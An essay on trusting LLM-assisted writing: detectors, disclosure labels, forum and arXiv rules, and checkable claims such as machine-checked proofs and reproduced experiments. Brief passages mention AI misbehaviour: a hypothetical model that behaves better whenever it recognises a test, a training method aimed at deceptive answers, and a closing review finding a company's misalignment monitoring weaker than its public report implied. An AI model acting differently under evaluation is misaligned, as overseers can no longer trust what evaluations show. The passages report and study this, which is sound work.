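Authors may also forget which ideas and sentences are their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of short solutions to eight problems and wrote a sentence about each, with or without a chatbot's help at each step. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of correctly identifying an idea's source were 95% lower when the chatbot had helped with only the idea, and 86% lower when it had helped with only the sentence.

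If someone got 90% right for work done alone, those reductions in odds would lower their accuracy to about 31% and 56%. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. The experiment used 40 brief items per person, and an author who has spent months on a paper would presumably remember more. Still, an author who mistakes a model's suggestion for their own idea could sincerely vouch for it.

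### Reading every line

An author can avoid much of this by checking each sentence and keeping only what they believe. Mirończuk (2026) gives a useful standard for this check in *When disclosure rules are not enough*. Authors have *authorial warrant* for a claim if they can understand, justify and defend it without treating the model's output as sufficient justification, even if they couldn't have produced the result from scratch. The standard applies to each claim separately because in large collaborations there may be nobody who can answer for the whole paper.

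This answers the weaker argument well. An author who meets Mirończuk's standard can explain why a sentence is there, whoever first typed it. The author can check a sentence like "I saw the drop in all three runs" in seconds, because they know whether it happened.

The reader doesn't know whether the author has checked the text, and AI can generate a promise that they have as easily as it generates the rest. Moderators at the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reported low-effort AI posts that opened by claiming the author had substantially edited and endorsed them. Some of those authors may have been sincere, but a LessWrong moderator was surprised by how badly people judge whether they stand behind LLM text as if they had written it themselves.

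Making authors formally responsible helps only where someone can catch a mistake. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* holds that researchers who use LLM text must remain responsible for every claim. That rule is sensible for a reference or a calculation, but it does little for an observation that nobody else can check. In that case, the author's reputation has to come from other claims that people have been able to check.

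### Ghostwriters and careless people

Politicians and executives published words that other people wrote long before LLMs. *Authorship Without Writing*, by Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, compares LLM users to senior authors on scientific papers, who may do little of the writing. A commenter on TsviBT's essay accepts the parallel with ghostwriters but argues that they were never a problem because they cost far more than an LLM. Their cost does explain why ghostwriting was rare in blog posts about AI training methods. Junior colleagues who write for a senior author also differ from an LLM because they may have run the experiment and can answer questions about it.

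Lay people already seem to distinguish between help from an LLM and help from a PhD student. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans judged researchers who delegated part of their work to one or the other. Participants trusted researchers who used an LLM less and expected their work to be less accurate. They knew nothing about how anyone had checked the result, so their answers show what people assume, not whether the work was worse.

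People also write careless or false things without a model's help. A post in *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a discussion on the Swift programming language forum, explains what usually limits this. A writer who is losing an argument may be tempted to say something convincing that they can't back up, but most people see that as a kind of lying, and those who do it often get caught. Someone who pastes in a model's answer may never notice the temptation, because the model has already written the unsupported sentence. Human carelessness therefore weakens the case for trusting human text, but it doesn't show that LLM text is equally trustworthy.

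Help from an LLM comes in degrees, and TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens as the author changes more of the text. Mirończuk's distinction between routine and cognitive delegation is more useful than a percentage. *Routine delegation*, such as formatting or language editing, ordinarily doesn't affect the author's judgement. In *cognitive delegation*, the output influences which claims, sources or interpretations the author adopts. The grammar edit that reversed a student's argument shows that a routine task can become cognitive delegation without the author noticing.

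In one case, Buck, a LessWrong author, generated a post with Claude Opus 4.1 and edited it substantially. The commenter who proposed the Collatz example said that two first-person statements in the post, including one about Buck's unsupervised time online as a teenager, were the sort of claim that would lose its value if an LLM had written it. Buck then posted the original draft, which contained both statements word for word. Both were Buck's own testimony, but readers of the finished post couldn't have known that.

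### Writing as evidence of thought

Readers also learn something from prose that makes no first-person claims. A transition between paragraphs suggests that the writer worked out how the ideas connect, and a well-chosen example suggests that they considered others. In *Writing is thinking*, jamescosullivan says that readers then extend "a kind of credit", assuming that the author noticed the obvious objection and has reasons to give if asked. The essay argues that a person with only a prompt has a hunch that fits thousands of different arguments, and that they find out which one they can defend by writing.

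This is persuasive for essays, where the argument is the main product, but less so for reports of experiments. A researcher may have done the hard thinking while designing the test, and have a sound result before writing the report. The essay concedes that much human writing, such as grant applications, was thoughtless long before LLMs.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) explains more exactly how a text can be evidence of what its author knows. It borrows two requirements from cryptography. Someone who has the knowledge must always be able to convince the other party, and someone who lacks it must almost never be able to. A long, detailed technical argument came reasonably close to meeting the second requirement until LLMs could write one for anybody.

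Questioning an author can restore some of the difference, because the questioner can choose each question after hearing the last answer, while a writer has to anticipate every question in advance. But the questioning probably has to happen live, since an author who replies in writing can ask a model for those answers too. Even a perfect test of expertise wouldn't show that a particular experiment took place, because a dishonest expert could pass it.

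### What an uncheckable claim is worth

A simple calculation shows how much more an uncheckable claim has to lose. Suppose acting on a true claim gains the reader 10, acting on a false one costs her 10, and ignoring a claim gains nothing. A check costs 1 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that the claim is sound, then

- acting on an uncheckable claim is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10
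- checking a claim, and acting on it only if it is true, is worth 10p − 1

The probabilities in the table come from the earlier invented set of technical texts.

| | Chance that a polished text is sound | Acting on an uncheckable claim | Best she can do with an uncheckable claim | Checking a checkable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 0.63 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Polish becomes cheap | 0.32 | −3.6 | 0 | 2.2 |
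| Unsound texts also double | 0.19 | −6.2 | 0 | 0.9 |

The checkable claim loses more value in absolute terms, 4.4 compared with 2.6, because it was worth more at first. But it keeps some value, while the uncheckable claim ends up with none. The reader should ignore an uncheckable claim once its chance of being sound falls below 0.5, whereas a checkable claim is worth checking down to a chance of 0.1. If she doesn't notice the change and keeps acting on polished, uncheckable claims, she loses an average of 6.2 on each.

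A claim counts as checkable here only if checking it costs no more than the answer is worth to the reader. At a probability of 0.19, that limit is 1.9. The lawyer might be able to have someone repeat the training experiment, but if that costs more than the limit, the claim is effectively uncheckable for her.

The value of an uncheckable claim also depends on how much a reader loses by acting on it if it is false. If that loss were only 2, the claim would still be worth about 0.3 at a probability of 0.19. A reader who tries a bad tip for getting better answers from a chatbot wastes only a few minutes. Acting on a false claim that a model is safe to use for medical advice could do much more harm.

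The calculation also gives both kinds of claim the same chance of being sound. People who want to deceive have a reason to prefer claims that nobody can check, so the chance for uncheckable claims may be lower than the table shows.

### Honest authors without a record

A reader who rightly ignores claims she can't check will also ignore true ones. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that once people have an incentive to lie, mere assertions lose their credibility, even when the speaker is honest. They expect easy imitation to do the most harm to people outside trusted networks and formal institutions.

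An engineer at an AI company might notice that a model behaves better whenever it seems to recognise a test, but be unable to share the logs. Readers who know the engineer's earlier work might give the report an 80% chance of being true, which makes acting on it worth 6. Readers who know only that the report is well written might give it a 19% chance, which makes acting on it worth nothing. The observation is true in both cases, so each reader who ignores it misses a gain of 10, and the engineer loses the chance to warn them.

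Avoiding LLMs doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because readers can't see how someone wrote a text. Buck could post an earlier draft, but an engineer who typed the report in one sitting has none. Even a draft would establish only who wrote the sentence, not whether it was true.

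## Detectors, labels and publication rules

Readers can't see how someone wrote a text, but they could find out from detection software or a label. That would restore some of the value of good prose as evidence, because clear writing by a person working alone presumably still indicates about as much as it did before LLMs.

The invented set of 1,000 technical texts gives an idea of how much. Its figures for the period after polish became easy to produce are consistent with authors using LLMs for 225 of the 300 sound texts and 569 of the 700 unsound ones, if every LLM text is polished and authors who don't use LLMs polish their texts as often as before. Suppose an accurate label now marks every LLM text.

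| | Sound | Unsound | Chance of being sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All polished texts, without labels | 285 | 595 | 0.32 |
| Polished texts with an AI label | 225 | 569 | 0.28 |
| Polished texts with no AI label | 60 | 26 | 0.70 |

The lawyer needed a chance of at least 0.375 that a text was sound before it was worth opening. With labels, she can go back to reading polished texts that people wrote themselves. But these include only 60 sound texts, compared with 240 before LLMs, and another 225 sound texts carry the AI label, so she skips them. Even perfect labels restore the signal only for texts that people still write unaided, and real labels are only as reliable as the people or tools that assign them.

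### Whether readers can tell

Most people are poor at recognising LLM text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy was 58% for texts that readers often use to judge an author's competence, such as personal statements and research papers.

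The count of two passing studies slightly understates readers' accuracy. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters instead of the number of judgements, so small studies had almost no chance of passing. In one of them, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Still, accuracy was also near 50% in most of the larger studies. Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much, since 20 experienced oral surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length papers in their own field only 54% of the time.

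A larger test of ordinary readers adds little evidence. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 people could not tell news items by six LLMs, the newest of them GPT-4o, from human ones. But LLMs wrote about 98% of the items, so fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgements in the data were of human text. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people rating at least five items each would have made more than 5,000 judgements.

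Experience with LLMs matters much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to label newspaper and magazine articles, half written by people and half by LLMs. On the first 60 articles, the four freelancers who didn't use LLMs for writing identified 57% of the GPT-4o articles and wrongly labeled about 52% of the human ones as AI. The five who often used LLMs for writing identified 93% and wrongly labeled 3%. Inexperienced readers were therefore about 1.1 times as likely to label an article as AI when it was AI-written as when it was human-written, while frequent users were about 28 times as likely.

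The five frequent users labelled another 240 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which brought the total to 300. Their majority vote was wrong about one of them. Individually they were less reliable, and one caught 17% of the o1-pro articles in a batch where the others caught at least 90%. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of someone who had already done well, so other frequent users may not be as good.

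The inexperienced freelancers took rare words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, but lay readers will find both throughout technical prose, whoever wrote it. Training may not fix this quickly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which training raised people's accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%.

### How software scores a text

An *AI-text detector* is software that estimates how much of a text an LLM wrote. Its developers typically train it on examples of human and LLM writing, from which it learns which patterns are more common in each. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that Pangram, a commercial detector, divides a text into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into an overall label. Whoever uses the scores has to choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more LLM text but also mislabels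 more human writing as LLM text.

The best detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on more than 36,000 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by an LLM. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

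One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, and some of the public texts may have been in the detectors' training data. But the detectors were at most 3.4% less accurate on stories newer than that data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also found few errors by Pangram 4, which flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before LLM text was common. An openly available detector flagged 1,593 of those pages (7.9%).

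Some chatbots can now recognise AI text, contrary to older advice. In a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as accurate and cost less than three cents per document, so the lawyer could run this check herself.

A low rate of false accusations is especially important where most authors are human. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts and LLMs wrote 1,000 of them. The table uses Russell and colleagues' error rates for people, and the rates for frequent users are averages over all 300 articles. For Pangram, it uses an assumed false accusation rate of 0.03%, because a test with no errors in 9,687 texts can't rule out a rate that high.

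| Who judges the posts | LLM posts caught | Human authors accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who doesn't use LLMs for writing | 567 | 4,680 | 89% |
| One frequent LLM user | 869 | 504 | 37% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 970 | 3 | 0.3% |

The open detector, with its 7.9% false positive rate, would make 713 false accusations. If LLMs wrote half the posts, only 6% of the frequent user's accusations would be wrong, so a reader can trust an accusation more on a site where LLM text is common.

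These error rates are for texts that came entirely from a person or entirely from an LLM, which excludes much technical writing. When an LLM had written up or polished a person's ideas, the best models in Desai and colleagues' smaller sample detected the LLM prose in 77 to 81% of cases. Some of these edits were tiny, and Pangram is designed to classify lightly edited text as human. That is reasonable when the edit only corrects commas, but a light edit can also change a claim, as happened when a grammar correction reversed a student's argument.

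Treating partly AI-written texts as AI catches more of them but also leads to more false accusations. When *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) counted "mixed" labels from GPTZero, another commercial detector, and accepted less confident results, false accusations rose about tenfold. GPTZero and an older version of Pangram disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles, and in 108 of them only Pangram detected AI.

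Technical posts may be harder to classify than news. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that Pangram works best on full sentences and more than 100 words, which rules out many comments. Pangram 4 missed about 29% of the non-English LLM texts in the web study. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero scores rose with the share of academic vocabulary and long words, with correlations of about 0.3. LLMs add such words when they polish a paper, so the correlation doesn't prove that detectors penalise academic style, but it is a reason to be careful with borderline scores.

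A reader judging whether an author understands the subject may care more about who had the ideas than who wrote the prose. Desai and colleagues asked models to identify both. When people wrote stories in their own words from an LLM's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas 98% of the time, compared with 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. The ideas in an explanation of a training method would probably be harder to attribute, because any competent writer would make many of the same points.

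### Marked blocks and automatic labels

Two forums that publish a lot of writing about AI have written detection into their rules. Until March 2026, LessWrong told authors who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, include nothing they hadn't verified and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The style rule in effect banned LLM text, and moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

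Authors must now put LLM output in a block marked with the model's name. This includes text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, and text that a model wrote and a person revised. Light editing is exempt, as are code and facts or arguments that authors find with a model's help but write up themselves. The site automatically rejects posts, including those by established users, if the text outside the blocks scores too high on its detector. The moderators said they would lower the cut-off.

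Neel Nanda, who has written popular posts there on interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), objected to the rule. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini write it up in the style of earlier posts, and edits the result. Read literally, the rule would have required Nanda to put entire posts into blocks, which Nanda expected readers to skip as "slop". Nanda would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. Another author was two-thirds of the way through a long series produced from dictation.

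The moderators replied that they hadn't been thinking of dictation, that light editing of a transcript was fine, and that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of Nanda's posts. This spares careful authors, but where the rule applies then depends partly on what the software flags and the moderators notice. A reader who sees no block can't tell whether the author wrote alone or had help that was hard to detect.

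Nanda suggested a tag showing how much an LLM had contributed. A moderator answered that marking a post as half AI-written would not preserve it as testimony, because readers still wouldn't know whether a phrase like "I was surprised" described anyone's experience. Readers can tell if the LLM-written passages are marked as separate blocks, as long as they notice where each block ends. One user at first thought only the paragraph with the model's name came from an LLM.

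The EA Forum first required authors to say at the top of a post if an LLM had written much of it. Some people disclosed AI use when they had used no AI or had used it only for research, while others vouched for low-effort AI text. Since July 2026, the forum has run Pangram on new posts and labelled those above a certain score as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. It chose the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled. Authors can dispute a label.

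When authors don't disclose their use of LLMs, readers also have less reason to trust unlabelled texts. If half of the LLM texts in the invented set went unlabelled, the chance that a polished text without a label is sound would fall from 0.70 to 0.36, and the lawyer would stop opening those texts as well. If a detector were used instead and missed only 3% of the LLM texts, the chance would be 0.61. Real self-disclosure may do worse than in this example, because careless authors are probably the least likely to disclose. So the forum's change is probably an improvement, even though its moderators judged Pangram's accuracy from their own experience with it.

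### Rules at preprint archives

SocArXiv, an archive for social science preprints, relies on people instead. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months, to relieve its moderators and give itself time to write a policy. When it released the policy in March 2026, its director, Philip Cohen, wrote that the archive would insist on human judgement and not defer to automated systems. He promised to try to be fair, but not to have an "algorithmically pure" policy.

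This will work only if the moderators are more like Russell and colleagues' frequent LLM users than like ordinary readers. People who review submissions every day may well learn to spot AI-written text. But even the frequent users, working alone, wrongly accused far more authors than the best software does.

arXiv's rule is closer to what a lay reader needs, because it punishes authors for failing to check LLM output and still lets them use LLMs. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans where a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". Examples include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to replace the figures in a table with real ones. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's computing section, told readers that nothing in such a paper can be trusted, according to Times Higher Education's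 *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report others. According to CERN Courier (2026), all co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share responsibility. After the one-year ban, an author can ask to return, but may first have to submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times.

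The ban gives authors a reason to check their papers only if arXiv catches enough of those who don't. Suppose checking a paper takes two hours, and an author would work 100 hours to avoid a year's suspension. Checking is then worthwhile if arXiv catches more than 2% of unchecked papers. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, warned Times Higher Education that the archive may receive thousands of papers a year with invented references and would have to judge each case and hear appeals. If it pursues only a few of them, authors will have little reason to check.

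The ban may also reach people who don't use LLMs. Sharp's *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* points out that a researcher can copy an invented reference by hand from a paper they trust. A year's ban seems severe for that, but the researcher did cite a source without looking at it, and readers rely on authors to look at what they cite.

A larger gap is that an author can check the references and remove the model's remarks without checking the analysis. Recent models rarely invent references, so unchecked papers will probably also contain less of the evidence arXiv looks for. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that quality-control tools don't stay useful for long because AI changes and users react to arXiv's measures.

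arXiv has also tried to reduce the volume of submissions. It already required review articles and position papers in computer science to be accepted elsewhere first, because LLMs had made papers without new results especially quick to write, as HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* reports. In September 2026 it received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, which produced almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit that arXiv introduced that October as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

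The limit started at two papers a month and applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author (telescoper, 2026). Submissions still rose to 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have grown faster without the limit, so the rise doesn't show that it failed. But readers can't use a limit on quantity to judge which of the remaining papers are sound.

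### What readers do with a label

A label can help only if readers notice it and respond to it sensibly. In October 2023, researchers in Germany had 508 adults read a chat in which an AI chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers.

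Over half of the participants failed a question about whether they had been told about the chatbot's sources, so many may have missed the warning. But the result was similar among those who answered correctly. The warning was also general, like the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. A warning that pointed to a particular doubtful claim might have worked better.

Naming the source had a clearer effect. In a second experiment, in February 2024, 1,059 adults read the same information attributed to either a chatbot or a human scientist. On average, they rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.11 out of 7 and the scientist's at 5.64. They rated the information's credibility at 4.96 when it was attributed to the chatbot and 5.38 when it was attributed to the scientist. The information was correct in every version, so naming the chatbot made people trust sound information less. The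 experiments didn't test whether a label would lower trust in false claims any further.

A label that makes readers distrust everything equally doesn't help them tell right from wrong. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half the model's answers were right, and people who saw its full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. If a label had reduced both rates by 20 percentage points, people would have rejected as many additional right answers as wrong ones, so their accuracy would have stayed at about 60%.

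The same label would lower readers' accuracy from 73% to 57% if the model were right nine times in ten, and raise it from 48% to 64% if the model were wrong that often. Anyone writing a general warning about AI therefore needs a good estimate of how often AI text on the subject is wrong, and that estimate will change as models improve.

A label can help more specifically by changing how readers interpret the other signals. The recruiters who learned which students had written without ChatGPT gave more credit to the best unassisted letters. Similarly, a lay reader could give more weight to a clear explanation when she knows a person wrote it, and less to jargon when she knows a model supplied it. This takes more skill than trusting labelled texts less, and the German experiments didn't test it.

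Labels based on prose also miss people who take their claims from AI but write in their own words. An EA Forum user objected that one author could accept an AI's mistaken research and write it up unaided, while another could use an LLM to express reasoning they had checked carefully. The forum would label only the second post. Labelling the lawyer's blog post as almost entirely AI-written would not show whether the researcher had run the test and counted the deceptive answers correctly, and the 40% figure could be wrong even if the post had no label.

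## Checking the claim itself

The lawyer wants to know whether the new training method really cuts deceptive answers by 40%, whoever wrote the blog post. How much she can find out depends on how hard the claim is for someone other than the author to check. Calculations that anyone can redo are the easiest to check, followed by proofs that a computer can verify, and then experiments that other researchers can rerun. Findings whose evidence the author keeps private are the hardest. When readers can no longer rely on good prose to judge a claim, claims that are easier to check are more useful to them.

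### A calculation anyone can redo

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. He had found it with the AI model Claude Fable. Few people can follow research in this field, but anyone who can multiply fractions can check half of the counterexample, and a computer can check the other half.

The conjecture concerns rules that turn several numbers into several new ones by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Mathematicians calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant from the rates at which the outputs change with the inputs. If it isn't zero at some point, different inputs close enough to that point give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule can be reversed, so no two inputs give the same output, however far apart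 they are. A counterexample is a rule that has such a determinant but gives the same output for two different inputs.

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, writes out the rule in full. With simpler letters, it turns x, y and z into

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

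If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, then u is −1/4, and v and w are 0. Now let x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

- u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- v = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two inputs give the same output, so the rule can't be reversed. The lawyer would need calculus to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, but *Jacobian conjecture solution* supplies short Mathematica code that verifies the counterexample. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

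Finding the rule was far harder than checking it. For the determinant to be constant, more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel out, while each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a blind search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Tao's post puts the number of cancellations at 1,299, although the formula beside it gives 1,329. This slip doesn't matter, because the counterexample doesn't depend on the authority of Tao, Alpöge or Claude. Checking the arithmetic is also safer than relying on a chatbot's opinion. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that shortly after the announcement, Claude told the blogger that nobody had found a counterexample.

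The check shows only that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions; it is still open in two. The check also can't show who deserves credit for the result or whether its authors behaved well. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covered a dispute over whether OpenAI's mathematics papers met academic norms. The company replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, but correctness was only part of the complaint.

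### Proofs that a computer checks

Most theorems need a long argument, and a reader can't confirm them by trying a few numbers. In a *machine-checked proof*, someone writes the argument in a formal language and a program verifies every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the most popular of these programs among mathematicians. A person or an AI gives Lean a theorem and its proof, and Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the basic rules of logic and theorems it has already verified. The proof can use theorems from mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000. If a step has the wrong sign, it won't follow from the one before, and Lean will reject the proof.

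Until recently, few authors could offer readers this kind of assurance. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and that Lean accepts as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

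Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A misstatement that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an author accidentally requires n to be both above 3 and below 3. Lean will accept a proof, because no such n exists and there is nothing to prove.

A Lean expert can usually compare a statement with the paper quickly, but not when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Defining what the theorem is about takes about 5,600 lines of code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.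 Many mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, but the proof does not rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier.

Someone other than the author also has to run the code. When Xena's author tried to run the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof passed. Lean has also had a bug of a kind that can let a false proof pass. Checking a proof in a second program helps guard against such bugs, and people checked the Jacobian counterexample in both Lean and Isabelle within a day.

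### What the code covered in OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematics problems. Mathematicians advising the company called the publication "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). An AI model that OpenAI had not released produced the results, so outsiders can't run it, but they don't need it to check a proof.

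OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. The next day it withdrew three that had none. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on a construction from that paper.

The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean catches errors. All three came from a single error, and more than half of the papers had no code, so the error could easily have fallen among them by chance. The better reason to trust the papers with code is that Lean would have rejected the faulty step. The figure of three out of 722 counts only what came to light in a day, so it isn't an error rate.

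That reason applies only if the code proves the result in the paper's title. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from section 5, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It published whatever code went with each paper, apparently before some of it was finished.

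As of November, nobody had systematically compared all the other statements with their papers, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures. A lawyer can't make the comparison herself. Being told that a paper comes with Lean code doesn't tell her whether the code states the main theorem or who outside the company has compared the two, but she can ask.

### Experiments that other people can rerun

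The claim about deceptive answers reports a measurement, so neither arithmetic nor Lean can establish it. Other researchers would have to get the same result. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) uses a standard definition, under which a result is *reproducible* if an independent team can obtain it with the original authors' code and data.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because the data or hardware was practically impossible to get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five. The success rate was 86% for papers with shared code and data, but 33% for those with only shared data. For the latter, the team had to write the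 code themselves and guess at choices the paper didn't mention.

Only seven papers had both code and data, so those percentages come to six out of seven and five out of fifteen. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Among papers that shared code, how well it was documented made no difference. Many attempts failed because the 40 hours ran out, which doesn't mean the original results were wrong.

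AI agents now attempt the same work. *RECLAIM* (2026) sorted machine-learning papers by what their authors had released and had several agents try to reproduce the claims. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers released with code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), 27% of those where it had to train the model first, and 12% of those without code. Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15% of the papers without code.

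These figures reflect the agents' abilities as much as the papers' reproducibility. The researchers had verified that the papers in the easiest group came with everything needed, yet every agent failed on most of them. A failed attempt is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose an agent reproduces half of the reported figures that the released code does produce and 5% of those that it doesn't. Success then multiplies the odds that a figure is right by 10, while failure only about halves them (0.50 ÷ 0.95 = 0.53).

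Released code also leaves out much of what someone needs to rerun an experiment. *ReproBridge* (2026) lists tasks they may face, such as resolving conflicts between software packages, working out the original settings, repairing the code that loads the data, and discovering how the raw outputs became the published score. A capable person or agent may fill these gaps without noticing, and so reproduce a result that a less capable one could not.

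AI researchers share more of their work than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and estimated that the proportion of reproducible results rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The researchers had LLMs assess what each paper documented and shared, then applied success rates from earlier work by Gundersen and others, without rerunning the experiments. The rise in sharing is solid, but the 64% depends on how well the old success rates fit newer papers.

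Most published results probably never get an independent test. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS invited people to reproduce its papers in 2019, participants took up only 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers. NeurIPS also has authors fill in a checklist, which appears in some papers and is easy for a lay reader to find. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper about training AI research agents, answers "No" to whether it provides open access to its data and code. The conference allows this answer, and its reviewers can't reject a paper just for leaving out code unless the code is central to its contribution.

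A reproduction repeats any mistakes in the original. If the author's program counts a polite refusal as an honest answer, another team that runs the program will get the same 40%. Researchers would have to try the trained model on a different test to find out whether it is less deceptive or only better at the first test.

### Evidence that stays inside a company

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The public version left out some of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the internal version.

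Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this more on the models' limited abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

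A careful outsider who read every public page would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. More time or expertise could not have corrected this view, because the evidence was in the other version.

The reviewers also worked only from the internal report, so they could spot omissions from the public version but not from the internal one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none affected its conclusions.

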